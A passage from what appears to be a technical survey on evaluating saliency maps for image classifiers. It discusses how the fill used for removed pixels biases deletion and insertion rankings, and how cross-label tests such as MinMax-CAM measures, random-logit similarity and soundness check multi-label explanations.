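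Many evaluators prefer blur to a uniform colour because it adds no sharp edges that might disturb the classifier, but blurred images can still be outliers (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022, *POLY-CAM*). A uniform fill such as grey also doesn't change pixels that are already that colour, so the test underestimates their importance (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022, *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*). Robustness metrics avoid a fixed fill by checking whether small changes to the marked pixels can alter the decision, but they cannot replace a removal test because a small change doesn't remove an object.

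### A disagreement on a linear model

The fill can change a ranking even when the model is a weighted sum, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c$ lowers this score by

$$w_i(x_i-c)$$

If a score is the weighted sum of two pixels with weights $w=(1,3)$ and values $x=(0.9,0.4)$, replacing pixel 1 with black ($c=0$) lowers the score by 0.9 and replacing pixel 2 lowers it by 1.2, so a correct map ranks pixel 2 first. With a dark grey fill ($c=0.3$), the drops are 0.6 and 0.3, so a correct map ranks pixel 1 first. The order switches at $c=0.15$, and replacing pixel 2 with any fill above 0.4 raises the score.

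Out-of-distribution inputs cannot explain this reversal, because a linear model applies the same formula to every input. One ranking correctly orders the pixels by their effect relative to black, and the other by their effect relative to dark grey. Some saliency methods depend on a reference value in the same way. Integrated Gradients gives the two pixels 0.9 and 1.2 with a black reference image, but 0.6 and 0.3 with a dark grey one. A removal test therefore favours methods whose reference matches the fill used in the test.

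*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for black fill. On a linear model, Input×Gradient, Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all rank pixels by $w_ix_i$, and no other order gives a lower deletion score.

Their second proposition, about noise, is the wrong way round. The fill adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, and the proposition states that plain gradients, which rank pixels by $w_i$, minimise the deletion score. The random number averages ½, so filling pixel $i$ *raises* the score by $w_i/2$ on average. If the test removes $d$ pixels in the order $u_1,\dots,u_d$ and adds up the scores after each step, the expected total is

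$$d\,s(x)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

The first pixels have the largest multipliers, so the total is lowest when the *smallest* weights come first. In the two-pixel example with $b=0$, the gradient's order gives a total of 7.7 and the reverse order gives 6.7. The proposition would hold if the fill subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected total. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under this noise depends only on the weights, while under black fill it also depends on the pixel values.

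### Deletion, insertion and the fill on real networks

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran deletion on over 2,000 validation images and changed only the fill. The 11 fills were black, a random colour, uniform noise, normal noise, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the image's own mean colour, pixels shuffled across the image, pixels shuffled locally, and two fills that scramble either the strengths (Fourier magnitudes) or the positions (Fourier phases) of the waves that make up the image.

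The deletion ranking changed considerably depending on the fill used to replace the removed pixels. The insertion ranking, computed on 14,000 explanations, was much more stable. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was just as unstable and the insertion ranking was slightly unstable.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion's stability across fills is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each image was to the network by the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from in-distribution ones. Insertion starts from an image containing only fill, so whatever the fill, it rewards maps that quickly make the image familiar to the network. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking could also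 be stable because it is correct.

The ideal fill would remove all information and keep the image familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how far the logits shrank as the fill covered more of the image. None of the existing fills achieved both goals, and those that removed information faster also pushed images out of distribution faster. With most fills, the network confidently recognised some class in an image made entirely of fill, so these fills were not neutral. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already used randomly ordered removal, with zero and noise fills, to show that scores fall partly because of lost information and partly because of isolated, unnatural pixels.

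Picard and colleagues propose making a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces no features in its penultimate layer:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns Fourier components into an image. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$. The magnitudes $r$ stay at the dataset's average, which keeps the result closer to natural images. If the search succeeds, the logits equal the last layer's biases. The resulting images looked very different for different networks.

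This fill gave a better trade-off than the existing ones. However, both measures depend on the features that the search is designed to shrink, so part of the advantage follows from how the fill was chosen. Showing that the fill also gives more accurate rankings would require maps whose correct order is known.

### Combining the two orders of removal

Removing random parts of an image shows how much damage a fill does, regardless of the saliency map. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) removed segments at random and measured the area $R$ under the curve of the classifier's score for the original class. They treat a high $R$ as a sign that the classifier still gives reliable answers. Inpainting with a diffusion model, which generates images, gave the highest values, while patches from other training images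 made the score fall steeply.

$R$ also depended on how the network was trained. A ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered images could still recognise the class when patches of mean colour covered much of the picture, but a standard ResNet-50 could not. Simple fills were more reliable with large segments, while inpainting was more reliable with small ones.

Picard and colleagues would take the same high value as a sign that the fill had failed to remove information. Either reading can be right, because the score may stay high when the image remains familiar or when the fill restores what the evaluator removed. $R$ alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a high value is not enough to justify choosing a fill.

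Blücher and colleagues combined five fills, four numbers of segments and two networks into 40 set-ups, and ranked several saliency methods on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most influential segments first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first gave 23. They therefore combined the two areas, $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$, into the *symmetric relevance gain*:

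$$\mathrm{SRG}=(R-A_{\text{most}})+(A_{\text{least}}-R)=A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{most}}$$

$R$ cancels, and the number of rankings fell to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two separate gains. The combination works because the first order separates the methods better when $R$ is high, and the second does when $R$ is low. With one fill for both orders, the measure equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, a measure Englebert and colleagues had proposed earlier.

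Picard and colleagues tested the measure with ten fills and twelve saliency methods and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' result to the earlier study, which lacked fills that remove much information. The number of methods may also have contributed, since twelve methods can be ranked in many more orders than the handful in the earlier study.

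The linear example shows that subtraction cannot remove every disagreement. With black fill, a map that ranks pixel 2 first has areas of 0.975 for one order and 1.125 for the other. Its symmetric relevance gain is therefore 0.15, and the opposite map gets −0.15. With dark grey fill, the signs switch. The measure also keeps the bias towards small labels. In the earlier example, the perfect map for the farmland would get 0.20 and the perfect map for the town would get 0.90.

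Blücher and colleagues also measured the advantage of a matching fill. They tested Shapley values using a simple inpainting algorithm as the fill. Shapley values computed with the same algorithm scored 0.47, while those computed with the mean colour scored 0.40. Both scores were above LRP's 0.35, so the matching fill did not change which method ranked first, but an advantage of 0.07 could easily change the ranking in a closer comparison.

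### Hiding the shape of the removed region

A fill can also reveal which pixels are missing. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using only masks that showed which pixels the saliency maps had selected. Masks from one method gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images. In a retraining test such as ROAR, the new classifier could therefore learn the class from the shape of the removed area.

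Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $x'$ is the filled image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The test should measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask can be worked out from the filled image, which is nearly always possible with a constant colour.

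*Noisy linear imputation* makes it harder to see which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Because neighbouring missing pixels depend on each other, the software solves for all of them together. The evaluation that uses this fill without retraining is called ROAD ("remove and debias").

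With a constant fill, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of about zero, with or without retraining. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, as the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

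Agreement between the two removal orders is encouraging, but it does not show that the shared ranking is correct. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested ROAD by blurring saliency maps or replacing each value with the highest one nearby. Neither change can add information about the classifier, but both lowered average accuracy in most comparisons. Lower accuracy counts as an improvement when the test removes the most relevant pixels first, so ROAD's score still depends on the shape of the mask.

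The fill itself is a likely reason. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels on CIFAR-10, so the fill restores an isolated missing pixel almost exactly, but it cannot restore the middle of a large hole. Maps that mark compact regions therefore remove more information than maps that mark the same number of scattered pixels. This is another reason to give random maps the same resolution as the real ones.

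### Preparing the classifier for missing pixels

Another remedy is to make the altered images familiar to the classifier. ROAR does this by retraining a network for every saliency method, which causes the problems described earlier. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the classifier once, on images with random parts removed, and uses it to test every method. Since these random masks do not depend on any saliency map, the classifier cannot learn the class from their shape.

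Their test removes a random part of the marked region. If the map marks $s$ of the image's $n$ pixels, the share of marked pixels to remove is

$$\alpha=\min\Big(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the share of the image the evaluator wants to remove, and $\beta$ is the largest share removed during fine-tuning. Capping the share at $\beta$ keeps the test from removing more than the classifier has learned to handle.

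To check the result, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a set of maps, so that they knew the correct order. The table shows how well each test recovered that order when it removed pixels from the marked region. A correlation of −1 means the test recovered the order perfectly, and +1 means it completely reversed the order.

| Test | Gradient-based maps, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
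|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| The same, with fine-tuning and the cap | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Random partial removal alone gave a perfect order in the other two columns, so fine-tuning and the cap helped only in the hardest case. When the tests removed pixels from outside the marked region, all four tests recovered the correct order. These results compare degraded copies of one method's maps at a time, which are easier to rank than maps from different methods.

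The main objection to fine-tuning, as with ROAR, is that the saliency maps explain the original classifier but are tested on a different one. The objection is weaker here because all saliency methods are tested on the same fine-tuned network, but the evaluator should still compare the two networks' scores on intact images. A team that trains its own classifier can avoid the problem by including images with randomly removed pixels in the training data from the start, using the same fill as in the evaluation, so that it tests the network it will use.

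*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) ranks 23 saliency methods using a similar approach. It trains networks on images with one patch missing, then removes one patch at a time and correlates the drop in score with the patch's saliency. The test images therefore resemble the training images. But like other tests that remove one region at a time, this test cannot detect redundant evidence.

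### Removal without a fill

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and can leave some of them out of its computation through *attention masking*, so it needs no replacement pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this with three constant fills for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. "Black" and "white" were ten standard deviations below and above the mean intensity. The third fill was the lowest intensity in each scan. These are deletion scores, so lower is better:

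| Map | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

The best method changes with the fill, but the differences between the top two are well within the error margins. The distance from the random map is more informative. Grad-CAM beats the random map by only 0.008 with black fill but by 0.176 with attention masking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* concludes that methods perform much like random masking under constant fills. Its figures support this only for black, since Grad-CAM and the random map differ by 0.153 when the constant is the scan's minimum. Both "black" and "white" lie outside the range of the test scans, so implausible fill values may be more of a problem than constant ones.

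Synthetic scenes also avoid the need to fill in removed pixels. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually. *ConEx* (2026) uses 500 of its images, in 50 classes, alongside ordinary insertion and deletion, to reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs. This is a useful check on a saliency method, but it requires a classifier trained on the artificial birds, so it cannot show how the method behaves on a hospital's X-ray classifier. A multi-label version would also need scenes with several labelled objects.

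### When the image has several labels

A fill can raise the score for a label when it is meant to remove evidence for that label. Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field in a satellite image with a black rectangle, and the classifier's score for agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image covered, the score was still 0.38. Perhaps the rectangle hid evidence against agricultural land, or perhaps the classifier associates dark rectangles with fields. Repeating the test with other fills helps to distinguish these explanations. If every fill raises the score, the covered area probably counted against the label, but if only black does, the fill is the more likely cause.

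Satellite images also have more than three colour bands, and the same number can mean different things in each. Klotz and colleagues point out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal band and that some radiation is always present in the near-infrared. A constant fill therefore needs a separate, plausible value for each band.

Blur causes the most trouble for labels that cover large areas, because a blurred field is still a large green area and a blurred sea is still blue. Suppose the original image scores 0.9 for farmland and a fully blurred version scores 0.6. The score would then rise by only 0.3 over an insertion test, which leaves less room to distinguish good maps from bad ones. The same blur might reduce the score for a small building to near zero, so the evaluator has to check the blurred image separately for every label.

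Filling the removed area with patches from training images can introduce labels. Blücher and colleagues describe how a natural-looking fill can make the classifier recognise a new class. In a single-label test, this usually lowers the original class's score. But in a collection where many photographs contain people, the patch that replaces a person may contain another person. Drawing patches only from images without the target label avoids this, though the patches can still contain context cues for that label.

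Inpainting may redraw a removed object based on the objects around it. If the test removes a horse that the map highlights but leaves its seated rider, the inpainting model may well paint another horse underneath. The score for "horse" then stays high, so an accurate map appears to have failed. Context cues present the same difficulty. Picard and colleagues show a classifier that identifies a husky by the snow around it. When the test removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, and therefore to the same deletion score.

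The fill made for one network also needs care. If an image made entirely of this fill produces zero activations in the penultimate layer, the probability of label $c$ is $\sigma(b_c)$, where $b_c$ is the label's bias. With biases of 0 for "person" and −4 for "horse", the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.02. Picard and colleagues want a neutral image to give almost equal logits for all classes, which makes sense for a softmax. Equal logits are not enough for separate sigmoids, because logits of 3 would give every label a probability of 0.95.

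### Choosing and reporting several fills

Since every fill leaves something in the picture, a ranking based on one fill is hard to interpret. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation's settings can substantially change its outcome. As protection, the paper proposes ranking methods across settings. For fills, this leads to the following procedure:

1. **State what removal means.** If users want to know how the classifier would respond if the object had never been there, a realistic background is appropriate. If they want to know what the object adds to an uninformative picture, a mean colour or a blur is closer.
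2. **Choose at least three fills with different weaknesses**, such as the mean colour, a strong blur and noisy linear imputation. For a transformer, add attention masking. Use each fill for both deletion and insertion.
3. **Test the fills before making any maps.** For each image–label pair, record the target label's score on the completely filled image and after removing random segments. Exclude the pair for that fill if the filled image still scores above the label's threshold. If random removal tends to raise a label's score, exclude the fill for that label. Apply the same exclusions to all methods and report how many there were.
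4. **Look for matching fills.** Occlusion, LIME and RISE use fills of their own, and Integrated Gradients uses a reference image. Test these methods with at least one fill that matches theirs and one that doesn't.
5. **Report each fill separately**, with a random map for comparison. Call one method better than another only if it leads by more than the error margin under every remaining fill. Otherwise, name the fills under which it leads. If readers need a single summary, average the ranks, because the range of scores differs from fill to fill.
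6. **Give enough detail for others to repeat the test.** This includes the exact fill values and whether they apply before or after normalisation, the width of the blur, the number of noise samples, the inpainting model and the size of the removed segments.

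## Checking that each map belongs to its own label

A removal test records only the target label's score, so a map can pass even if it marks every object in the picture. Suppose a horse fills 20% of a photograph and its rider 10%, and the score for "horse" starts at 0.95 and falls in proportion to the share of the horse removed. A map that marks only the horse gets a deletion score of 0.10, one that marks horse and rider equally gets 0.14, and a random map gets 0.48. The map of both objects scores almost as well as the map of the horse alone, and it would also do well for "person", so a method could return it for both labels and pass both tests.

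An even cruder map can score well if the test ignores how much of the image the map highlights. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues built "Fake-CAM", a map that equals 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel. They scored it on Average Drop, the percentage of the target score lost when the classifier is given only what the map highlights, so lower is better. On a ResNet-50, the drop was 0.38% for Fake-CAM and 8.61% for the best real method.

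To catch such maps, an evaluator needs a *cross-label test*, which measures what one label's map does to the scores of the other labels.

### Four measures from two altered images

David and colleagues adapted Average Drop to images with several labels and added three measures. For each map $M$, the classifier scores two altered versions of the original image $x$. The *kept* image $M\odot x$ shows what the map highlights, and the *hidden* image $(1-M)\odot x$ shows the rest, where $M$ has values from 0 to 1. Let $Y^c$ be the target label's score on the original image, $O^c$ its score on the kept image and $\bar O^c$ its score on the hidden image. Let $N$ be the set of labels present alongside the target.

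$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{\max(0,\,Y^c-O^c)}{Y^c}, \qquad \mathrm{ADO}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y^n-O^n)}{Y^n}$$

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{\max(0,\,Y^c-\bar O^c)}{Y^c}, \qquad \mathrm{ARO}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y^n-\bar O^n)}{Y^n}$$

| Measure | Image | Whose score falls | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (AD) | Kept | Target label | Low |
| Average Drop of Others (ADO) | Kept | Co-present labels | High |
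| Average Retention (AR) | Hidden | Target label | High |
| Average Retention of Others (ARO) | Hidden | Co-present labels | Low |

The word "retention" is misleading because all four formulas compute a drop, so anyone who implements the measures from their names alone will get two of them backwards. An Average Retention of 80% means that the target label lost 80% of its score when the marked region was hidden. An Average Retention of Others of 1% means that the other labels lost only 1% of theirs.

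The $\max(0,\cdot)$ in the formulas also discards every rise in a score, so the measures miss cases where a rider makes the horse harder to recognise. An image with a single label has no co-present labels, so ADO and ARO would divide by zero. Such images have to be left out, since counting them as zero would lower both averages.

David and colleagues average each measure within a class and then across classes. They also combine the measures in pairs using the harmonic mean. $F_1^-$ combines the two errors, AD and ARO, and should be low, while $F_1^+$ combines the two gains, AR and ADO, and should be high.

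### One photograph by hand

For example, a photograph might score 0.95 for "horse" and 0.88 for "person", and have two maps for "horse". The first map marks mostly the horse. Its kept image scores 0.90 for "horse" and 0.22 for "person", and its hidden image scores 0.19 and 0.77. The first map's AD is therefore (0.95 − 0.90)/0.95, or about 5%, and its ADO is (0.88 − 0.22)/0.88, or 75%. The second map covers both objects. Its kept image still scores 0.95 and 0.88, and its hidden image scores 0.05 and 0.04.

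| Map for "horse" | AD | ADO | AR | ARO | $F_1^-$ (low is good) | $F_1^+$ (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the horse | 5% | 75% | 80% | 12.5% | 7% | 77% |
| Horse and rider | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

$F_1^+$ correctly gives the second map the worst possible value, but $F_1^-$ gives it a perfect score, even though hiding the map's region destroys almost all the evidence for the rider. This happens because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. That is useful for combining gains, since one bad result should keep the score low. But $F_1^-$ combines errors, so one small error produces a good score even when the other is very large. An all-ones map has an AD of zero and an empty map has an ARO of zero, so both get a perfect $F_1^-$.

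The fix is to subtract each error from 100%, so that higher is better, before combining them. Poppi and colleagues do this with Average Drop (AD) in their combined score. The harmonic mean of 100% − AD and 100% − ARO is 91% for the first map and 9% for the second. Reporting the four measures separately is even safer.

### MinMax-CAM and the results of 2022

David and colleagues designed a method to go with these measures. MinMax-CAM takes the target label's score and subtracts the average score of the co-present labels:

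$$J_c = S_c-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}S_n$$

It then makes a CAM map of $J_c$ instead of $S_c$. On a CAM architecture, this only changes the weight of each feature map $k$, from $w_k^c$ to

$$\alpha_k^c = w_k^c-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}w_k^n$$

Suppose one feature map responds to riders and has a weight of 1 for "horse" and 3 for "person". Its new weight in the "horse" map is −2, so the rider disappears from that map.

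Subtraction can also add things that don't belong. If a feature map has a weight of 0 for "horse" and −2 for "person", its new weight is 0 − (−2) = 2. The "horse" map now highlights a region that counts against "person" and is irrelevant to horses. A variant called D-MinMax-CAM prevents this by treating positive and negative weights separately:

$$\alpha_k^c=\max(0,w_k^c)-\frac{1}{|N|}\max\Big(0,\sum_{n\in N}w_k^n\Big)+\frac{1}{|C|}\min\Big(0,\sum_{i\in C}w_k^i\Big)$$

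$C$ contains all the labels in the image, including the target. In the example, the weight becomes 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, and the final ReLU usually removes the region.

The comparison, published in 2022, covered three older methods as well. One was CAM itself. Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's weights to cover large objects and several objects of one kind, and Score-CAM weights each feature map by the classifier's score when that feature map masks the image. These are the results for Pascal VOC 2007 with a ResNet-101:

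| Method | AD (low is good) | ADO (high is good) | AR (high is good) | ARO (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 25.24% | 32.73% | 16.54% | 2.44% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.90% | 12.48% | 14.04% | 3.94% |
| Score-CAM | **10.79%** | 14.72% | 14.94% | 3.43% |
| MinMax-CAM | 32.58% | 44.03% | 14.27% | 1.28% |
| D-MinMax-CAM | 39.25% | **46.49%** | 12.00% | **1.16%** |

Score-CAM preserves the target label best, so it would rank first on Average Drop (AD) alone, but its maps leave the other labels with about 85% of their scores. MinMax-CAM lowers the other labels' scores three times as much, but its AD is also three times as high. The pattern was the same on COCO, where Score-CAM had an AD of 9.62% and an ADO (average drop of the other labels) of 24.45%, compared with 40.22% and 68.04% for MinMax-CAM.

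The measures favour MinMax-CAM because two of them reward what it was designed to do. It removes evidence that the labels share, and ADO rises whenever the kept part of the image contains less evidence for the other labels. CAM is the fairest comparison because it differs from MinMax-CAM only in lacking the subtraction. The subtraction raised ADO by 11 points but worsened AD by 7. The worse AD could mean that the maps became too small, or that they lost something the classifier used to recognise the target. MinMax-CAM also needs a list of the labels present. In practice this list would come from the classifier's predictions, so an evaluator should use predicted labels too.

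The AR column is odd because hiding the region marked by any of the five methods lowered the target label's score by at most 17%, whereas with a VGG-16 network the drop was between 31% and 43%. This may be partly because the masks are soft, so a pixel with a saliency of 0.5 appears at half brightness in both images. The ResNet-101 may also have recognised many objects from what remained.

Score-CAM's published $F_1^-$ of 2.20%, which beats D-MinMax-CAM by 0.01 points for the best score, looks like an error. The harmonic mean of Score-CAM's AD and ARO in the table is 5.2%. Averaging class by class can lower the value somewhat, but for the other four methods the published figure is within one point of the harmonic mean calculated from the table.

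### Putting the dog's mask on the cat

Stalder and colleagues ran a more direct cross-label test on five VOC classes: bottle, car, cat, dog and person. They took every test image that contained a cat, masked it with each of the five class masks in turn, and recorded the classifier's probability for "cat". They did the same for the other four classes. They cut off each mask at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. On the unmasked cat images, the probability of "cat" was 72.78%.

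| Method | Cat mask (high is good) | Dog mask (low is good) | Person mask (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 60.55% | 6.33% | 5.74% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.74% | 8.99% | 5.85% |
| RISE | 49.61% | 41.89% | 36.02% |
| Explainer with Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.62% | 59.21% | 54.16% |

The last method would rank first in a test of the target label alone, because its cat masks preserve nearly all of the score, but its dog masks also preserve most of that score.

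These are softmax probabilities, which have the drawbacks described earlier. With 20 classes, a classifier with no preference gives each class 5%, so the explainer's 6.33% is close to the lowest value one would expect. The softmax may also explain why the explainer's own "person" masks raised the probability of "person" from 69.37% to 71.01%. Repeating the test with sigmoid probabilities would show how much evidence for the target label each mask leaves.

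RISE's poor result probably comes more from the size of its masks than from confusing cats with dogs. Its masks for unrelated classes leave almost as much of the cat as its dog masks do, and on car images all four wrong masks leave between 30% and 34%. Grad-CAM's wrong masks, by contrast, leave about 6% of "cat", except for the dog mask, which leaves 9%, so there the two animals do seem to interfere a little. Keeping the same percentage of pixels for every mask would separate the effect of mask size from confusion between classes.

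The test also counts an image as a cat image whether or not it contains a dog, so in many of these images the dog mask explains an absent label. A method can do well on those images by returning an almost empty mask, and the explainer's training explicitly penalises large masks for absent labels. Producing separate masks for a cat and a dog in the same image is harder, so an evaluator should report a second table that uses only images containing both.

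### Do the maps change when the label changes?

The *random-logit test* needs no masking, so it takes less compute than masking-based checks. It makes one map for the target label and one for a randomly chosen other label, then measures their similarity, usually with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. If the two maps are nearly the same, at least one of them cannot usefully explain its own label.

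Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give a striking example. For a picture of a cat and a dog, one LRP rule produced maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that looked identical. The rule passes only positive relevance backwards, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, $C=c\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting vector $v$,

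$$Cv=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$$

The label determines $v$, which now affects only the factor in brackets. Every label therefore gets the same map $c$, only brighter or darker, and normalising the brightness removes this difference.

This can happen within a few layers. Suppose there are two regions and each layer sends 70% of a region's relevance back to the same region and 30% to the other. The map for "horse" starts as (1, 0) and the map for "person" as (0, 1). After one layer the maps are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70), after two they are (0.58, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.58), and after five they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505).

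Sixt and colleagues found that most methods with modified backward rules, though not DeepLIFT, ignored the network's later layers. Some versions of LRP have this problem, but the basic rule, which keeps negative relevance and is equivalent to Input×Gradient in simple ReLU networks, does not. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a partial defence of the affected methods. It argues that their maps represent the input information used in the decision, not how much each input mattered. On this view, similar maps for different labels are not necessarily wrong, but they still wouldn't help someone who wants to know which part of the picture belongs to which label.

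Klotz and colleagues applied the random-logit test to multi-label satellite images. Their formula gives the similarity itself, but their tables treat higher scores as better, so the published scores appear to be one minus the similarity. Grad-CAM scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the three datasets, and LRP between 0.22 and 0.29. Random maps scored highest, averaging 0.97, because two independent sets of random numbers have almost no similarity.

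The test can therefore show that a method is bad, but not that it is good. To detect the random maps, the evaluator can add a simple control: make two maps for the *same* label, with different random seeds if the method uses them, and check that they are much more alike than the maps for different labels.

The choice of the second label also matters. With 20 labels, most random choices will be absent from the image, while the hard cases involve two labels that are both present, so the two groups need separate averages. Klotz and colleagues also warn that maps can be similar for a good reason. If a third label influences both of the labels being compared, its region can correctly appear in both maps.

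### Can a map make the model accept an absent label?

The soundness test detects the opposite failure, where a map creates evidence instead of finding it. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, the top-ranked pixels are gradually restored to a grey image, and the label's probability is averaged over the process. The map is complete if this average is not much lower than the original probability, and sound if it is not much higher. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and an image's final score is the worst one over all labels.

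In one of their examples, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With little smoothing, their method had perfect completeness for both labels, but its map for "desktop computer" raised the average probability to 0.29, so its soundness was only 0.44. More smoothing lowered the average to 0.15 and raised soundness to 0.89, while completeness fell only to 0.97. The version with little smoothing would have scored higher on an ordinary insertion test.

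Soundness has a serious loophole for multi-label images, because a method can score well by returning the top label's map for every label. That map contains no special evidence for absent labels, so it rarely raises their scores. One earlier mask-based method did this and matched the best soundness in the comparison, 0.84. On photographs with both elephants and zebras, its "elephant" and "zebra" masks were identical and showed both animals. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method reuse its masks this way, its soundness also rose, without any loss of completeness. They detect this reuse by measuring completeness for the labels that the classifier did *not* rank first, and a cross-label test would also detect it.

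Gupta and colleagues left the multi-label form of soundness open, but an evaluator can apply the definition to one sigmoid output at a time. Because soundness is a ratio, a rise from 0.002 to 0.004 counts the same as a rise from 0.3 to 0.6, although only the second could make the classifier accept the label. Gupta and colleagues set a floor for very small probabilities, but this helps only below the floor. A more practical version for multi-label classifiers would count how often an absent label's map raises that label's score above the threshold at which the classifier assigns it.

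The other difficulty is that the classifier can miss a label that is present. If a zebra scores only 0.2 because there is also an elephant in the image, a good zebra map may hide the elephant and raise the score to 0.7. The soundness formula would penalise this map even though the zebra is real. The count should therefore include only labels that are absent from the image, which requires complete annotations. *Semantic-Aware Representation Learning via Conditional Transport for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2025) shows VOC 2007 images in which its classifier recognised objects that the annotators had left out, so an evaluator should look at the worst cases before concluding that the map is at fault.

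### When the rider is evidence for the horse

All the cross-label measures above assume that a good "horse" map leaves the rider out. If the classifier uses riders to recognise horses, a map of all the evidence has to include the rider, and ADO will penalise it for being faithful. To see how serious this is, compare three classifiers, where $h$ and $r$ are 1 if the horse and the rider are visible and 0 if not:

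$$z_A=-3+6h, \qquad z_B=-3+3h+3r, \qquad z_C=-3+6\max(h,r)$$

Classifier A uses only the horse. B uses the horse and the rider equally, and either one alone is enough for C. All three give "horse" a probability of 0.95 on the complete photograph.

| What is visible | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and rider | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Horse only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rider only | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
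| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A "horse" map that covers both objects leaks under classifier A but is correct under B. Under B, neither this map nor one of the horse alone scores well on both AD and ADO. If the "person" score depends only on the rider and also falls from 0.95 to 0.05 without him, a map of the horse alone has an excellent ADO of 95% but an AD of 48%. A map of both objects has a perfect AD of 0% but the worst possible ADO, also 0%. MinMax-CAM's high ADO and high AD on VOC are what one would expect if some of the classifier's evidence were shared like this, but also if the maps were merely too small.

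The objection is correct, but cross-label tests are still useful. A low ADO is a reason to investigate, and the table above shows how. Its columns for the three classifiers differ, and they can be filled in without a saliency map.

### Removing the rider from the picture

To tell a leaking map from a classifier that relies on context, the evaluator removes the *co-present object* and records the *target* score:

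1. **Choose images with two labelled objects and an outline of each.** COCO provides outlines. The region to remove must come from the annotators, since using the map would make the test circular.
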